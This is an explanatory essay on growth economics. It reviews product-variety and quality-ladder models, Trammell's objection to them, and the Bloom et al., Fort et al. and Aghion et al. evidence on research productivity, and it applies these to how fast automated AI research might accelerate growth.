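| Lines kept | Income right after the cut | Quality growth per year | Time to regain the old path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 79% | 4% | 12 years |
| 1/8 | 50% | 16% | 5 years |
| 1/64 | 25% | 128% | 13 months |
| 1/1,000 | 10% | 2,000% | 6 weeks |

(The growth rates are continuous, so 128% a year means a factor of about 3.6 per year.)

There is no optimal point at which to stop cutting the number of product lines. If an authority keeps halving the number of lines, each time after quality has risen by a factor of e (about 2.7), every round multiplies income by 0.79 × 2.7, or about 2.2, and takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time, so income becomes infinite at a finite date even though the research force never grows. A deep enough first cut brings that date as close as one likes.

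Taken literally, this requires that the number of lines can shrink towards zero without ever reaching one last product, and that researchers can switch products instantly. Trammell grants that neither is realistic. But the first rows of the table don't depend on such extremes, and even with some friction, a large cut in variety combined with subsidies for the remaining lines would be enormously profitable. He disbelieves the result mainly because any country, firm or philanthropist could have done this at any time, and nobody has.

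The available estimates don't suggest that variety adds much to productivity. *Product Variety* reports a study by Christian Broda, Joshua Greenfield and David Weinstein of trade among 73 countries from 1994 to 2003. New imported varieties added about 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity in the typical developed country, out of total growth of about 2%. The study counts only imports, so it probably understates the effect in rich countries that make many of their own inputs. *Product Variety* also describes data on more than 5,000 British plants, whose productivity grew faster after suppliers of obsolete inputs had closed. In a pure variety model, losing a supplier can only lower productivity. Low estimates of the value of variety strengthen Trammell's objection, since dropping product lines that add little does not reduce productivity much.

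Commenters on the post looked for weak points in the cost side of the calculation. Under the formula, losing half of all products costs 21% of income whether a society is poor or rich. One reader asked whether other assumptions about preferences could rescue the models. If people tire of having more of the same as they grow richer, a rich society would lose far more than 21%, and the cut might not be worthwhile. Trammell replied that such a model can be built but needs careful tuning. As people tire of the existing products, each percentage increase in variety is worth more to them, so growth would speed up unless later products started out ever less productive or cost ever more to launch. Another reader raised the idea that variety exists because people want distinctive things. Trammell thought this can't be the main reason, because pencils also come in a great many brands.

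In *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (February 2026), Trammell keeps the argument and puts a finite number on the gain. Trammell estimates that, under standard assumptions, permanently reducing variety to early modern levels would raise welfare as much as a roughly 100-fold rise in the level of income. A simple calculation gives a gain of this size. For someone whose satisfaction depends on the logarithm of income and who discounts the future at 3% a year, a permanent increase in growth of Δg is worth as much as multiplying income by e^(Δg/0.03). Cutting the number of product lines to a ninth raises growth from 2% to 18%, which is worth a factor of about 207, and the lost variety reduces this to about 100.

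The 2026 paper is also more critical of the two ways Trammell described in 2025 to defend the models against his objection. At the time, he thought one of them was reasonable. The two defenses have different consequences for automated research.

### First way out: crowding within a line

The objection fails if extra researchers on a line hardly speed it up. Young's model, alone in its class, has this property. A firm that wants to sell quality q next period, when today's best is q₀, needs a labour force of

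F = f × e^(μ × q/q₀)

where f and μ are constants. Cost rises exponentially with the size of the improvement, so the improvement rises only with the logarithm of the labour. The growth rate is the logarithm of the improvement, and therefore depends on the logarithm of a logarithm. When a reader of the post asked for the equation, Trammell answered that progress in Young's model "looks like log(log(researchers))".

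Firms in this model choose the improvement q/q₀ = (θ − 1)/μ. If a period lasts 20 years, with θ = 4 and μ = 2, quality rises by a factor of 1.5 per period, or about 2% a year. The next table compares what happens on a ladder and in Young's model when the labour on a line increases.

| Labour per line | Growth per year on a ladder | Growth per year in Young's model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% |
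| 20 | 40% | 5.5% |
| 1,000 | 2,000% | 8.0% |
| 1,000,000 | 2,000,000% | 10.6% |

Cutting product lines still helps in Young's model, but the gain is finite. A planner acting for everybody would choose faster improvement than the market delivers, because firms ignore the benefit of their progress to later firms. If the planner values income 20 years ahead half as much as income now, Young's equations imply that quality should triple every 20 years, on a twentieth as many lines as the market has, and that cutting further would do more harm than good. Income would fall by 63% at first and take about 29 years to catch up.

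Trammell considers an even stricter version, in which no number of researchers can improve a line faster than some fixed rate. He finds this plausible, since perhaps no team, however large or brilliant, could double the efficiency of an assembly line in five minutes. Aghion and colleagues include such a cap in their model to rule out the extreme solutions Trammell describes. They set it high enough that it never binds in the market outcome.

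With such a cap, full automation of the economy still makes growth accelerate, because machines can build machines. Suppose the stock of machines can copy itself at 10% a year, and the efficiency of every production process improves at the capped rate of 5% a year. Machines then copy themselves 5% faster each year. Growth is 10% at the start, 20% after 14 years and 40% after 28 years, by which time output has risen about 400-fold, compared with 16-fold at a constant 10%. The cap therefore makes growth double-exponential, whereas one-number models predict faster, hyperbolic growth for the same event.

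The cap is more restrictive for software on fixed hardware, which has no machines that build machines. Suppose the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, as in the standard takeoff model, and the number of product lines is proportional to the number of researchers. With θ = 4, A's growth rate equals Q's growth rate plus a third of A's own, so A grows 1.5 times as fast as Q. If Q can't grow faster than the cap, A can't grow faster than 1.5 times the cap, and growth is exponential at best. Ord reaches a similar conclusion without product lines. Every round of AI improvement probably takes some minimum time, so as AI takes over more of the work, growth should climb from its human rate to a much higher one and then stay there, in what he calls a "machine-speed exponential". The cap in these arguments could be very high, and for software it is likely to be far above anything possible on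 an assembly line, because a change can take minutes to write and hours to test.

The 2026 paper calls severely diminishing returns "empirically questionable." It also argues that if researchers on the same line get in each other's way this badly, extra researchers would not have accelerated growth even without new lines. The assumption therefore almost rules out the scale effect by itself, and the opening of new lines explains little.

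### Second way out: past research was wasteful

The other possibility is to accept the conclusion. Perhaps the world could have had hyperbolic growth long ago by concentrating research on a few products, but didn't because every entrepreneur needs their own invention to make a profit. In Trammell's words, we keep "reinventing the wheel", which gives us only slightly more variety. AI researchers that coordinated well enough to avoid this could then produce extremely fast growth, even if they were no smarter or more numerous than the human researchers of several generations ago and could not copy themselves or build anything.

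Trammell finds this much less plausible than the first way out. Concentrating a small research force on fewer products would be an inexpensive experiment, and the gains would be enormous if it worked. Companies and governments have also tried something close to it. Research effort on computer chips, for example, rose 18-fold, but the chips' rate of improvement didn't increase.

Still, the case shows how much a forecast of automated research can depend on what happens to M. Suppose that on the day AI takes over software research, each line improves at 100% a year (continuous rate), and that on any line progress is proportional to the number of researchers, with no fishing-out at all. If the AI researchers spread out over new lines as their number grows, researchers per line stay constant and A grows at 150% a year, with a doubling every five and a half months, for as long as the model applies.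 If they all stay on the existing lines, researchers per line grow with A, and

dA/dt = A²

with time in years and A = 1 at the start. This is hyperbolic growth, with a first doubling after six months and an infinite A after a year. The first doubling takes almost the same time in both cases and would not reveal which of them was under way.

A model with one state variable can't represent the first case. There, λ is 1 and β is 0, so the standard condition for acceleration, λ > β, is met, but whether progress accelerates depends entirely on whether new lines open. For AI companies, the nearest equivalent of an unnecessary line would be a model that closely resembles a competitor's and exists because each company needs its own product. A single developer, or a group of AI systems working for one, would have less reason to open such lines than competing companies would.

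### Which escape to believe

If neither way out is convincing, the spreading of research over more products is probably not the main reason growth has failed to accelerate, as the 2026 paper concludes. That leaves fishing-out as the leading explanation. Trammell's best guess in 2025 was already that fishing-out accounts for most, but not all, of the long decline in progress per researcher. He was reluctant to dismiss the product-variety explanation, which many growth theorists hold, but he also gave a reason to discount their number. Economists who think Jones solved the problem in 1995 move on to other questions, so those who keep writing about it are disproportionately the ones who disagree.

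The models also need exact values, and a reader of the post asked about this. Trammell replied that two papers by Peretto, one of them with Filippo Massari, seem to avoid that problem but make the excess of variety worse.

Crowding and fishing-out are easy to confuse in data because both make a larger research force look less productive. In Young's model, a line slows down only because of the number of people working on it at the same time, so a team of constant size would improve its product at a constant rate forever. With fishing-out, the same team would make slower progress as the product got better. The 18-fold increase in research on chips is compatible with either explanation. Separating them requires following individual lines for decades and comparing how fast they improve with how many people work on them and how much they have already improved.

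## Do ideas run out within a field? The measurements

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017; final version 2020) contains the best-known long-run records of individual lines of research. It covers computer chips, four crops, new drugs, deaths from cancer and heart disease, and several hundred companies. For each, the paper estimates how much research it takes to sustain a constant percentage rate of progress.

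### Counting ideas and researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of A divided by the number of researchers. If 100 researchers improve a product by 2% a year, and twenty years later it takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. In a quality-ladder model, it would have stayed constant. An idea here means a percentage improvement, however many inventions it took. Bloom and colleagues grant that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

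"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives the number of skilled people the money could have hired. An R&D budget of $100 million at earnings of $100,000 counts as 1,000 researchers, even if half of it was spent on equipment. Less talented researchers earn less, so they also count for less. Dividing by consumer prices instead would make research seem to be getting less productive even in an economy where a constant number of researchers kept growth steady, because wages rise with productivity and R&D spending would therefore rise faster than prices.

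### Chips, crops, medicine and companies

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | fell 12-fold | 4.5 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | fell 4-fold | 2.5 |
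| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold | −0.9 |
| Public companies, by sales | three decades | 4-fold | fell 9-fold | 1.1 |
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | fell 41-fold | 3.4 |

The chip figure is based on the R&D of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers. Many of them also work on other things, so the result depends on how much of their spending is counted as research toward Moore's law. Across the whole industry, the narrowest count gives an 8-fold rise in effort and the broadest gives a 26-fold rise. Transistor counts grew by about 35% a year, so the estimate of β ranges from 0.14 to 0.22.

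Crop yields improved far more slowly, roughly doubling between 1960 and 2015, while research on better seeds grew enormously. Corn has a β of 7.2, so doubling its yield cuts the percentage gain per researcher to about 1/147 of its previous level, whereas doubling the transistors on a chip cuts it by only 13%. The result can also depend heavily on which research counts as part of a field. For cotton, ideas became easier to find if research on pesticides and herbicides is included.

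Medicine doesn't fit a constant β. The effective number of drug researchers rose 9-fold after 1970, while the number of new drugs approved each year showed little trend. Research productivity fell 11-fold by 2007, then partly recovered, leaving it down 5-fold by 2014. For cancer, Bloom and colleagues divide the years of life saved per 100,000 people by the number of published clinical trials. The result rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s, then fell from more than 8 years per trial in 1985 to just over 1 in 2006. A field can apparently get easier before it gets harder, as a first success leads to others.

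Case studies may not be typical, so Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded US companies, using growth in sales, market value or employment as a proxy for new ideas. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average, and stayed roughly constant at fewer than 5% of the companies. This evidence is broader than the case studies but less precise, because sales can grow for many reasons besides new ideas.

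The β values in the table are hard to compare because they depend on the unit of progress. If engineers measured chips by a speed that grows with the square root of the transistor count, the same research would produce half as many doublings, and β would be 0.4 instead of 0.2. A β for transistors or bushels per acre therefore can't simply be applied to the efficiency of AI software.

### Crowding and fishing-out in the same data

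Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1, so they attribute the entire decline to fishing-out and none to crowding. As a check, they repeat the calculation with λ = 0.75. Research productivity for chips then falls by 5.1% a year instead of 6.8%, which lowers β from 0.19 to 0.15.

The ratio λ/β is about 5 in both versions because it equals the growth rate of A divided by that of research, here 35/6.8. The chip record therefore determines the equivalent of r for chips, but not λ − β, which sets the pace of an acceleration and is 0.81 in one version and 0.60 in the other. Estimating λ and β separately would require a line of research in which effort suddenly jumped or stalled. But crowding alone can't explain the record. With β = 0, steady progress during an 18-fold expansion of research would require λ = 0, meaning that all the additional researchers achieved nothing.

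### Whether new lines make up for old ones

Falling returns within single lines contradict the models of Young, Peretto and others, but they leave open whether new lines make up for the decline in old ones. For example, steam gave way to electricity and electricity to semiconductors, so a study of steam engines alone would have found only falling returns.

Bloom and colleagues answer with figures for the whole economy. If all growth came from new lines, and these were as easy to open as ever, total research productivity would have stayed constant, but it fell 41-fold.

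A mixture could still go undetected in both tests. Suppose an economy grows by 2% a year, both in 1930 and today. In both years, 100 researchers open new lines, which adds half a percentage point. Everyone else improves old lines, which adds the other 1.5 points, but their number has risen from 900 to 22,900. Total research is up 23-fold for the same growth, as in the US data, yet the 100 people on new lines are as productive as they were in 1930.

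Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this loophole but think it unlikely. They know of no growth model in which the population grows and the number of people opening new lines doesn't. In the example, moving 100 more researchers to new lines would raise growth by half a percentage point, and somebody should have noticed that. Still, their data don't separate research on old lines from research on new ones, so they can't rule it out. If the loophole is real, AI systems researching new lines would achieve far more than the historical average suggests.

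### Patents per dollar

Bloom and colleagues infer the supply of ideas from growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, instead look separately at how research leads to patents and how patents lead to growth. They matched US patents to Census records of all private companies with employees from 1977 to 2021.

Fort and colleagues find no decline in how many patents research produces. Patents per dollar of R&D, adjusted for consumer prices, rose by about half from the late 1970s to the mid-2010s. The ratio fell among companies listed on the stock market, but their share of US patents also shrank, from 63% to 55%. A 10% increase in a company's R&D went along with about 2.5% more patents at the start of the period and nearly 5% more at the end. Fort and colleagues also checked whether companies were producing fewer patents than their research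 would predict, using 18 combinations of patent measure, research measure and sample, and found a clear long-run decline in only two. Both use plain patent counts, and one uses R&D spending, the most direct measure of research, so the evidence is less one-sided than two out of 18 suggests.

The link between patents and growth also held up. Companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, most strongly in the later years. Growth common to all companies, whatever their patenting, weakened, especially after 2002. Goldschlag, who also co-wrote the patent study, and Ozimek suggest several possible causes. Ideas may spread more slowly from leading companies to the rest, the labour force is growing more slowly, and established companies use regulation and political connections to hold off competitors. If they are right, a vast number of AI researchers would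 not automatically produce an economic boom.

Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, reach a similar conclusion about fishing-out. They estimate that US companies' output of new knowledge increases with the stock of existing knowledge. The best companies' research productivity also rose over time. A downward trend common to all companies remains, which fishing-out as they define it can't explain.

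These results conflict with Bloom and colleagues' findings less than the titles suggest. In Jones's law with λ = 1, the number of new ideas per researcher is proportional to A^(1 − β). If β is between 0 and 1, this number rises as knowledge accumulates, even though percentage growth per researcher falls. Suppose the stock of patents triples and patents per researcher rise by half. Then 3^(1 − β) = 1.5, so β is 0.63. Each researcher produces more patents but enlarges the stock by only half the former percentage. Klüppel and Knott ask whether new knowledge decreases as the stock grows, which would require β above 1, the severe case Jones illustrated with his pond. Their answer does not rule out milder fishing-out, with β between 0 and 1.

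The stable link between patents and growth has a similar limitation. Fort and colleagues relate a company's growth to the percentage growth of its patent stock. A company with 100 patents needs 10 new ones to increase its stock by 10%, while a company with 1,000 needs 100. A stable link therefore implies that each new patent adds less to growth as the stock gets larger.

Even the β of 3.4 for the whole economy may be compatible with a value below 1 for patents. If the stock of ideas grows by 7% a year and productivity by 1.5%, a β of 3.4 in units of productivity is a β of 0.73 in units of ideas. The disagreement is mainly about why productivity grows so much more slowly than the stock of ideas, and Fort and colleagues have evidence on this that Bloom and colleagues lack. Slow diffusion between companies would hold back the economy, but it would matter much less to an AI developer that uses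 its improved software for its own research.

### The rise and fall of topics

Patents and productivity figures don't show when a field opens or how long it lasts. In *The Life Cycle of Ideas*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026) tried to observe both in their own discipline, economics. They used an algorithm to sort the abstracts of some 300,000 economics articles from 1950 to 2020 into 90 topics, based on which words occur together. An article can belong to several topics. For example, the algorithm assigned a famous 1988 paper on economic development 37% to economic growth and 3% to a topic on dynamic models.

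Of the 90 topics, 62 rose to a single peak in their share of all articles and then declined. Five declined throughout and eight were still growing. The other 15 mostly recovered after a decline, which doesn't fit the idea that every topic steadily runs out of ideas. The average topic rose slowly, and its share of articles twenty years before the peak was about 4 percentage points below its peak share. Topics that peaked in recent decades followed much the same curve as those that peaked before 1980.

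A topic's share can fall even if its ideas aren't running out, because when some topics' shares rise, others have to fall. The number of articles on a typical topic kept growing after its share peaked, as did the citations they received. New topic pairings that lasted at least ten years also appeared at a steady rate. Aghion and colleagues conclude that ideas eventually become harder to find within each topic but not in economics as a whole.

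That conclusion depends on treating articles as output. Bloom and colleagues use medical publications as a measure of research effort, and by that measure a rising number of articles would only show that more people were working. The number of economists publishing in the selected journals grew by 4.7% a year and the number of articles by 3.2%, so articles per author halved about every 48 years. Aghion and colleagues attribute this decline to authors increasingly publishing in other journals too. Their method also fixes the number of topics at 90 throughout, so it can show attention moving between topics but can't measure whether the field is getting broader.

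Fort and colleagues found a similar burst in patents. They define breakthrough patents as those that differ most from earlier patents while resembling later ones. These surged during the personal computer and internet boom of the late 1980s and 1990s, then dropped sharply and began to recover. Total patenting kept rising, so a field can be past its most original period and still produce many patents.

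### The burden of knowledge

Research can also slow down even when plenty of ideas are left. Benjamin Jones, a different economist from Charles Jones, argued in 2009 that each generation of researchers has more to learn than the last before it can add anything new. He called this the burden of knowledge. As evidence, he showed that inventors were getting their first patents at a later age and that research teams had grown.

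Suppose a scientist masters a field at 25 and retires at 65, leaving 40 years for research. If the field gets deeper and mastering it takes until 30, 35 years remain, an eighth less, even if the undiscovered ideas are as good as before. Scientists can shorten their training by specialising, but then several of them must work together on a problem that one person used to solve. In the measurements by Bloom and colleagues, this burden would appear mostly through larger teams, since companies' R&D budgets don't pay for the years at university. Fort and colleagues note that Benjamin Jones used a model to connect age and team size to economic growth, but didn't test the connection on growth data.

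With fishing-out, the remaining ideas are harder for everyone, however much they know. The burden of knowledge arises because each person has to learn the field from the beginning. AI developers avoid much of this burden, because they train a model once and then run as many copies as they have chips for. Some of the historical decline in research productivity may therefore not carry over to automated research, and a β estimated from human research would then be too high. Some of the burden remains, since a deeper field may require more training, and each copy still has to read the code and results relevant to its task. None of these studies measures how much of the decline comes from the burden of knowledge and how much from fishing-out.

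### Where growth comes from

*How Destructive Is Innovation?* (2019), by Daniel Garcia-Macia, Chang-Tai Hsieh and Peter Klenow, uses changes in employment to infer which kinds of innovation produce growth. It distinguishes between companies improving their own products, taking over a rival's product with a better version, and creating something entirely new. A takeover moves many jobs at once from the old producer to the new one, whereas a company that improves its own product usually changes its workforce only a little. Very large job gains and losses are too rare in US data for takeovers to be the main source of growth. The paper attributes about three quarters of productivity growth from 2003 to 2013 to companies improving their own products.

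A takeover also improves an existing line, so new lines contribute less than the remaining quarter. But the method is indirect because the data cover companies and jobs, not products. A company that replaces one of its products with something quite different may appear only to have improved it.

### From measurements to parameters

A model with several lines needs at least three numbers from this evidence: the rate of fishing-out on each line, the life span of a line, and the shares of growth that come from old and new lines. Each needs some conversion before it can be applied to automated research.

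The safest fishing-out measure to transfer to a model is the ratio of progress to research effort, measured in the same units as the model's A. There is also no reason to give every line of research the same value. Chips and corn differ so much that a single average would describe neither well, and an AI system's progress would depend heavily on which lines it worked on.

The life spans of research topics are measured in years, but a topic presumably ages with the amount of research done on it. If a topic peaks after 100 people have worked on it for 20 years, 10,000 equally good AI researchers working on it from the start would reach the same point in about ten weeks if crowding didn't slow them. With λ = 0.6 they would need about 15 months, because a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only 16-fold. Both figures assume that topics peak because their best ideas are gone.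 Some economics topics may have peaked because a crisis ended or fashions changed, and more researchers would not make those peaks come sooner.

The split of growth between old and new lines is the least certain of the three. Even if the three-quarters figure is right, it is a share of growth, not of research. Shifting AI researchers towards new lines would raise growth if those lines receive a tenth of all research and produce a fifth of growth, but the researchers should stay on the old lines if new lines receive half of all research and produce the same fifth.

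## New fields that replace exhausted ones

In the models of Young, Peretto and others, a team of constant size can improve the same product forever, but the records of chips and crops contradict this. Aghion and colleagues keep the rest of these models but assume that every product line eventually runs out of possible improvements. Growth continues because newcomers keep finding new lines to improve. In their example, manufacturers developed the film camera from a simple box into the single-lens reflex. When little was left to improve in film cameras, the digital camera allowed new work on sensors, image processing and software.

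### The life of a line

The model separates two kinds of work. Development improves an existing line, and only the firm that owns the line does it. Research finds a new line, and only newcomers do it. (In reality, established firms do both. Kodak, for example, developed the first digital camera.)

A new line starts at 87% of the average quality of all lines on the market. While it is live, its quality rises by 4.4% a year. Each live line runs dry at random, at a rate of 0.23 a year, so the average line stays live for a little over four years. A dry line stops improving, while the average quality keeps rising by about 1.7% a year. Once its quality is down to 87% of the average, the dry line leaves the market.

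Suppose a line stays live for ten years. It gains 2.7% a year on the average and ends up 14% above it. Then it loses 1.7% a year, and takes another 16 years to fall to the exit level. It spends 26 years on the market, or 2.6 times as long as it was live. The factor of 2.6 is the speed of live lines divided by the growth of average quality, and it is the same for every line. Write γ for the speed of live lines, ε for the rate at which they run dry and gQ for the growth of average quality. The share of lines that leave each year is then

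d = ε × gQ / γ

which is 0.23 × 1.67 / 4.4, or 8.7%.

Growth of income per person follows from the same quantities:

g = n/(θ − 1) + γ × (n + d)/(n + ε) − n × (1 − q^(θ − 1))/(θ − 1)

Here n is population growth (1% a year), θ is the elasticity of substitution between products (4, as before), and q is the starting quality of a new line relative to the average (0.87). The first term is the gain from variety, 0.33 percentage points. In the second term, (n + d)/(n + ε) is the share of live lines, 41%, which is multiplied by 4.4% a year to give 1.78 points. The last term subtracts 0.11 points because the extra lines that a growing population brings start below the average. The sum is 2% a year.

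### How far to trust the numbers

Aghion and colleagues chose four parameters so that the model would reproduce four facts about the US economy: 2% growth, an exit rate of 8.7%, an average of 18.1 employees, and the spread of sizes among large establishments. The model matches all four exactly, but this does not test it, because it has as many free parameters as facts to match.

The last three facts describe establishments (single places of business, such as a shop or a factory), which stand in for product lines. A restaurant that closes therefore counts as an exhausted line that dropped out. The rate of 0.23 does not measure how long technologies last. Lines here remain active for about four years, whereas the economics topics in the previous section typically gained ground for twenty years or more before they peaked. Aghion and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration of possible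 magnitudes.

The calibration shows how much the split of growth can differ from the split of research. In the model's accounts, improvements by established firms produce 89% of growth. Garcia-Macia and co-authors put the share at about three quarters, and Aghion and colleagues attribute much of the gap to their assumption that new lines start so far below the average. The same parameters imply that of every 100 workers, 70 make products, 9 improve existing lines and 21 open new ones. New lines therefore take 70% of innovation work but account for very little measured growth, although growth in quality would stop without them.

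The share of live lines is a state variable in this model. If two economies have the same number of lines, average quality and workforce, but live lines account for 60% of sales in one and 20% in the other, quality initially grows by about 2.6% a year in the first and 0.9% in the second. A single number describes both economies only after their shares have converged. A sudden wave of new lines, or a few years without any, would therefore change growth for some time afterwards.

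### Two assumptions that carry the result

The first is that a new line starts at a fixed fraction of today's average quality. If new lines always started from the same absolute level, each line's gains would disappear when it left the market. Only variety would grow, and income would rise by 0.33% a year instead of 2%. The same problem arises if new lines benefit from past progress but less than proportionally. The average would then have to pull further and further ahead of the starting level, which is impossible when each line can improve by only a limited amount.

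In support, Aghion and colleagues cite a study by Bradford Jensen, Robert McGuckin and Kevin Stiroh, which found that newer generations of US manufacturing plants were more productive when they opened than older ones had been. This shows that some progress carries over to newcomers, but not that all of it does. It is also weaker evidence about radically new technologies, which often start out much worse than the mature ones they later replace.

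The second assumption is that opening a line takes a constant amount of labour, about 49 worker-years in the calibration, so its cost rises with wages. If costs rose faster than profits, the number of lines would lag behind the population and the scale effect would return. The evidence on firm numbers and entry costs described earlier supports this for the US economy, but the assumption could fail for software research on fixed hardware. If opening a new line mainly takes large experiments, the number of lines cannot grow in proportion to the number of AI researchers, and the added researchers will crowd onto existing lines.

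### What cheaper research would do

Aghion and colleagues do not model automation, so the calculations here are not theirs, though they use the paper's equations and parameters. The speed of live lines depends on two costs:

γ = (θ − 1) × (cost of opening a line) / (cost of improving one × q^(θ − 1))

The cost of opening a line limits how many firms enter. If that cost falls, more firms enter, each line earns less, and its owner has less reason to improve it.

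In the paper's model, a subsidy covering 10% of firms' development costs raises long-run growth by almost 0.5 percentage points, after a temporary dip of about 4 points while workers move out of production and research. A 10% subsidy for finding new lines lowers long-run growth by about 0.43 points. AI that lowered only one of these costs would act like a subsidy for it. If AI halved both costs, γ and long-run growth would not change, but the economy would have twice as many lines and a one-time income gain of 26%.

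These results assume that lines run dry at a fixed rate of 0.23 a year, however fast firms improve them. If ideas run out because people use them up, a line that improves twice as fast should run dry twice as fast.

| | Today | Live lines improve twice as fast | They also run dry twice as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of live lines per year | 4.4% | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Rate of running dry per year | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
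| Lines leaving per year | 8.7% | 16% | 18% |
| Growth of quality per year | 1.7% | 6.0% | 3.4% |
| Growth of income per year | 2.0% | 6.4% | 3.8% |

Doubling the speed of development more than triples growth in the first case but only nearly doubles it in the second. The paper's subsidies also lose more than half their effect if lines are exhausted in proportion to their improvement. The development subsidy then adds 0.2 points, and the research subsidy subtracts slightly less.

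The formula for the exit rate explains why. Rearranged, it says that

gQ = d × γ/ε

where γ/ε is the total improvement of an average line over its life, about 19%. With 8.7% of lines replaced every year, quality grows by 0.087 × 19%, or 1.7%. Faster development with correspondingly faster exhaustion leaves the 19% unchanged, so quality can grow twice as fast only if firms replace lines twice as fast.

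If newcomers find no more lines than before, the outcome depends on whether the economy can do without the exhausted ones. In the model it can, so exhausted lines leave before anyone replaces them, the number of lines falls by half, and income drops by 20%. Quality still grows twice as fast as before, so income returns to its old path after about 12 years. But if every line does a job the others can't, exhausted lines have to stay until a replacement arrives. The share of live lines then falls from 41% to about 20%, and quality grows by 1.7% a year, the same as before. AI systems may be closer to this second case, since a developer can't drop training data or the code that runs the model just because it has stopped improving.

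### Opportunity as a stock

A simpler model makes the same constraint explicit with two state variables. Growiec and Schumacher (2012), in *Technological opportunity, long-run growth, and convergence*, track knowledge A and technological opportunity B, the stock of openings that researchers haven't yet used. Incremental innovations turn opportunity into knowledge one for one. Radical innovations add to opportunity but have no direct use. With the constants and the numbers of researchers set to 1, and both exponents to 0.5, the equations are

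dA/dt = √B and dB/dt = √A − √B

If A and B both start at 100, incremental and radical innovations each run at 10 a year. If AI then speeds up incremental work tenfold and leaves radical work as it was, knowledge rises by 78 in the first year, 41 in the second and about 20 in the third. By then opportunity has almost run out, and knowledge grows by about 16 a year, roughly the pace of radical innovation. Radical innovation is faster than at the start because the larger stock of knowledge helps radical innovators too.

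Growiec and Schumacher conclude that growth would halt if incremental work benefits more strongly from opportunity than radical work does from knowledge. But their equations don't seem to imply a halt as long as anyone keeps working on radical innovation, because each radical innovation adds new opportunity. Growth would instead slow to the pace of radical innovation, as in the example. They also find that the economy can swing between phases of rapid and slow growth without any outside shock.

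### New ideas from old ones

Both models specify the resources needed to find new fields but don't explain where the fields come from. In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) proposes that new ideas come from combining existing ones, much as new plant varieties come from crossing existing ones. Each successful idea can then be combined with all the others.

The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example with 100 ideas, which form 4,950 pairs. Researchers test every pair and find that 1% are useful. Those join the stock of ideas and form new pairs.

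| Round | Ideas at the start | New pairs to test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1.6 million |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million |

If a test costs $1 million, the entire output of the US economy in 2020, about $21 trillion, would pay for 21 million tests. That is more than enough for the sixth round but only a seventh of what the next one needs. From then on, the number of possible ideas no longer matters, because researchers can't test them all. Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited by our capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones, rather than by their supply.

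His formula for the number of new ideas per period, as Privileggi (2010), in *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models*, restates it, is

ΔA = H × π(J/H)

where H is the number of new combinations, J is the money spent on them, and π is the chance that a combination succeeds, which rises with spending per combination. When H is enormous, each combination gets almost nothing, and π is roughly proportional to J/H. H then cancels out, and the number of new ideas is proportional to spending alone. Weitzman assumes that a constant share of output goes into research, which leads to steady exponential growth.

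The stock of untested combinations is a second state variable only in the early phase. Later, two economies with the same A and the same budget progress equally fast, even if one has more untested combinations left. But abundant combinations do not guarantee growth. In *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, Tsur and Zemel (2006) model a society that chooses how much to spend on research. They find that an economy stagnates if the long-run return on capital is too low compared with people's impatience, or if it starts out too poor.

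Weitzman's model predicts that automated research will not run out of new fields and that its pace will be limited by the capacity to test them. Suppose that AI researchers on fixed hardware do the testing, and that software efficiency, A, is proportional to the number of ideas found. The number of researchers is then proportional to A, and so is the number of new ideas per year. Growth is therefore exponential, which is the dividing case of r = 1. If 1% more ideas made software more than 1% more efficient, growth would be hyperbolic, and if the gain were less than 1%, growth would slow down. The model does not determine which is the case.

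The weakest assumption is that the useful share of combinations stays constant. It could fall if ideas that are already elaborate combinations are harder to combine, or rise if AI learns to recognise promising pairs. According to the essay's account of Weitzman's results, growth can halt in the first case and become infinite in the second. Jones's recipe model avoids the problem by assuming that researchers can examine every combination without using any resources. The essay points out that if examining each one did take resources, the number of combinations needed for the next improvement would outgrow any exponentially growing supply of resources, and progress would slow.

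### AI that predicts useful combinations

Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2018), in *Finding Needles in Haystacks*, model AI as a tool for predicting which combinations are worth trying. One of their examples is Atomwise, a company whose AI predicts which molecules might work as drugs. Each researcher can draw on only A^φ of the A existing ideas, where φ lies between 0 and 1. With φ = 0.5 and 10,000 ideas in the world, a researcher can use 100. Those 100 ideas form Z = 2^100 combinations, counting combinations of any size. Discoveries per researcher are proportional to

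(Z^σ − 1)/σ

where σ measures how well researchers can search the combinations. As σ approaches zero, the expression turns into the logarithm of Z, which is proportional to A^φ, and the model becomes Jones's law with β = 1 − φ.

The table shows the yearly growth rate of A with a constant number of researchers and φ = 0.5.

| Existing ideas | Ideas one researcher can use | Growth with σ = 0 | Growth with σ = 0.1 |
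|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 6.9% | 10% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.5% | 7.5% |
| 1,600 | 40 | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.7% | 102% |

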